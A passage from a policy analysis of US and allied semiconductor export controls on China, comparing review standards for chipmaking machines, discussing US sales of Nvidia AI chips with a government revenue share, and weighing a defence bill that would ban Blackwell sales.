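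The fit is worse for etching and deposition, where Chinese firms already sell machines and the quality gap that makes allied restraint effective is shrinking. The review should detect this, but its wording is open to dispute. The April substitute compares Chinese machines with the one "sold by the global market leader", while the June amendment compares them with those of American and allied suppliers in general. If a Chinese etcher matched an average Japanese model but not Lam's best, etching would still be a chokepoint under the April standard, but perhaps not under the June one. The April standard seems better for tasks that only the best machine can do, and the June standard for tasks where a plant can use a lesser machine instead.

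Because officials would repeat the review every year, they could drop a machine once China had caught up.

### What selling AI chips did to the American case

While the United States pressed allies to sell China fewer machines, it alternated between restricting and allowing chip sales to China. In the summer of 2025, it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 and took a share of the revenue. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, and the government would take 25 percent. A year later, Washington still allowed H200 sales case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Blackwell chips are one generation newer than the H200.

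A government can coherently allow chip sales while withholding the machines that make chips, because a chip becomes outdated within a few years, while a lithography machine can produce chips for decades. Chinese firms that can buy from Nvidia also have less reason to buy from Huawei. But a government that takes a cut of the sales appears willing to set aside its security concerns for money. A Dutch minister can fairly ask why ASML should give up sales of older machines when an American company is selling China advanced AI chips.

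The reversals also make it harder to predict how long American restraint will last. Suppose an ally sees a 20 percent chance each year that Washington will trade the controls away. In the earlier repeated game, a government at φ = 4 with that doubt would restrict before the target ran short. It would not restrict afterwards, because it would then have to be 84 percent sure that the regime would survive the year, and it is only 80 percent sure. An ally might reasonably put the risk lower, since American policy has been steadier on machines than on chips, but the same administration decides both.

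Some of the bill's sponsors have had the same worry. Schumer and Kim joined Senator Elizabeth Warren at a news conference in September about Trump's meeting with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, as Democrats pressed the president over AI export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The defence bill would write some limits on chips into law, which a president can't lift as easily as a regulation. It would ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months and require a licence for remote access to AI chips, according to McGuire. That would answer part of the Dutch complaint. But if the bill passed in December 2026, the Blackwell ban could lapse in mid-2028, while the controls on allied machines would run until the end of 2031.
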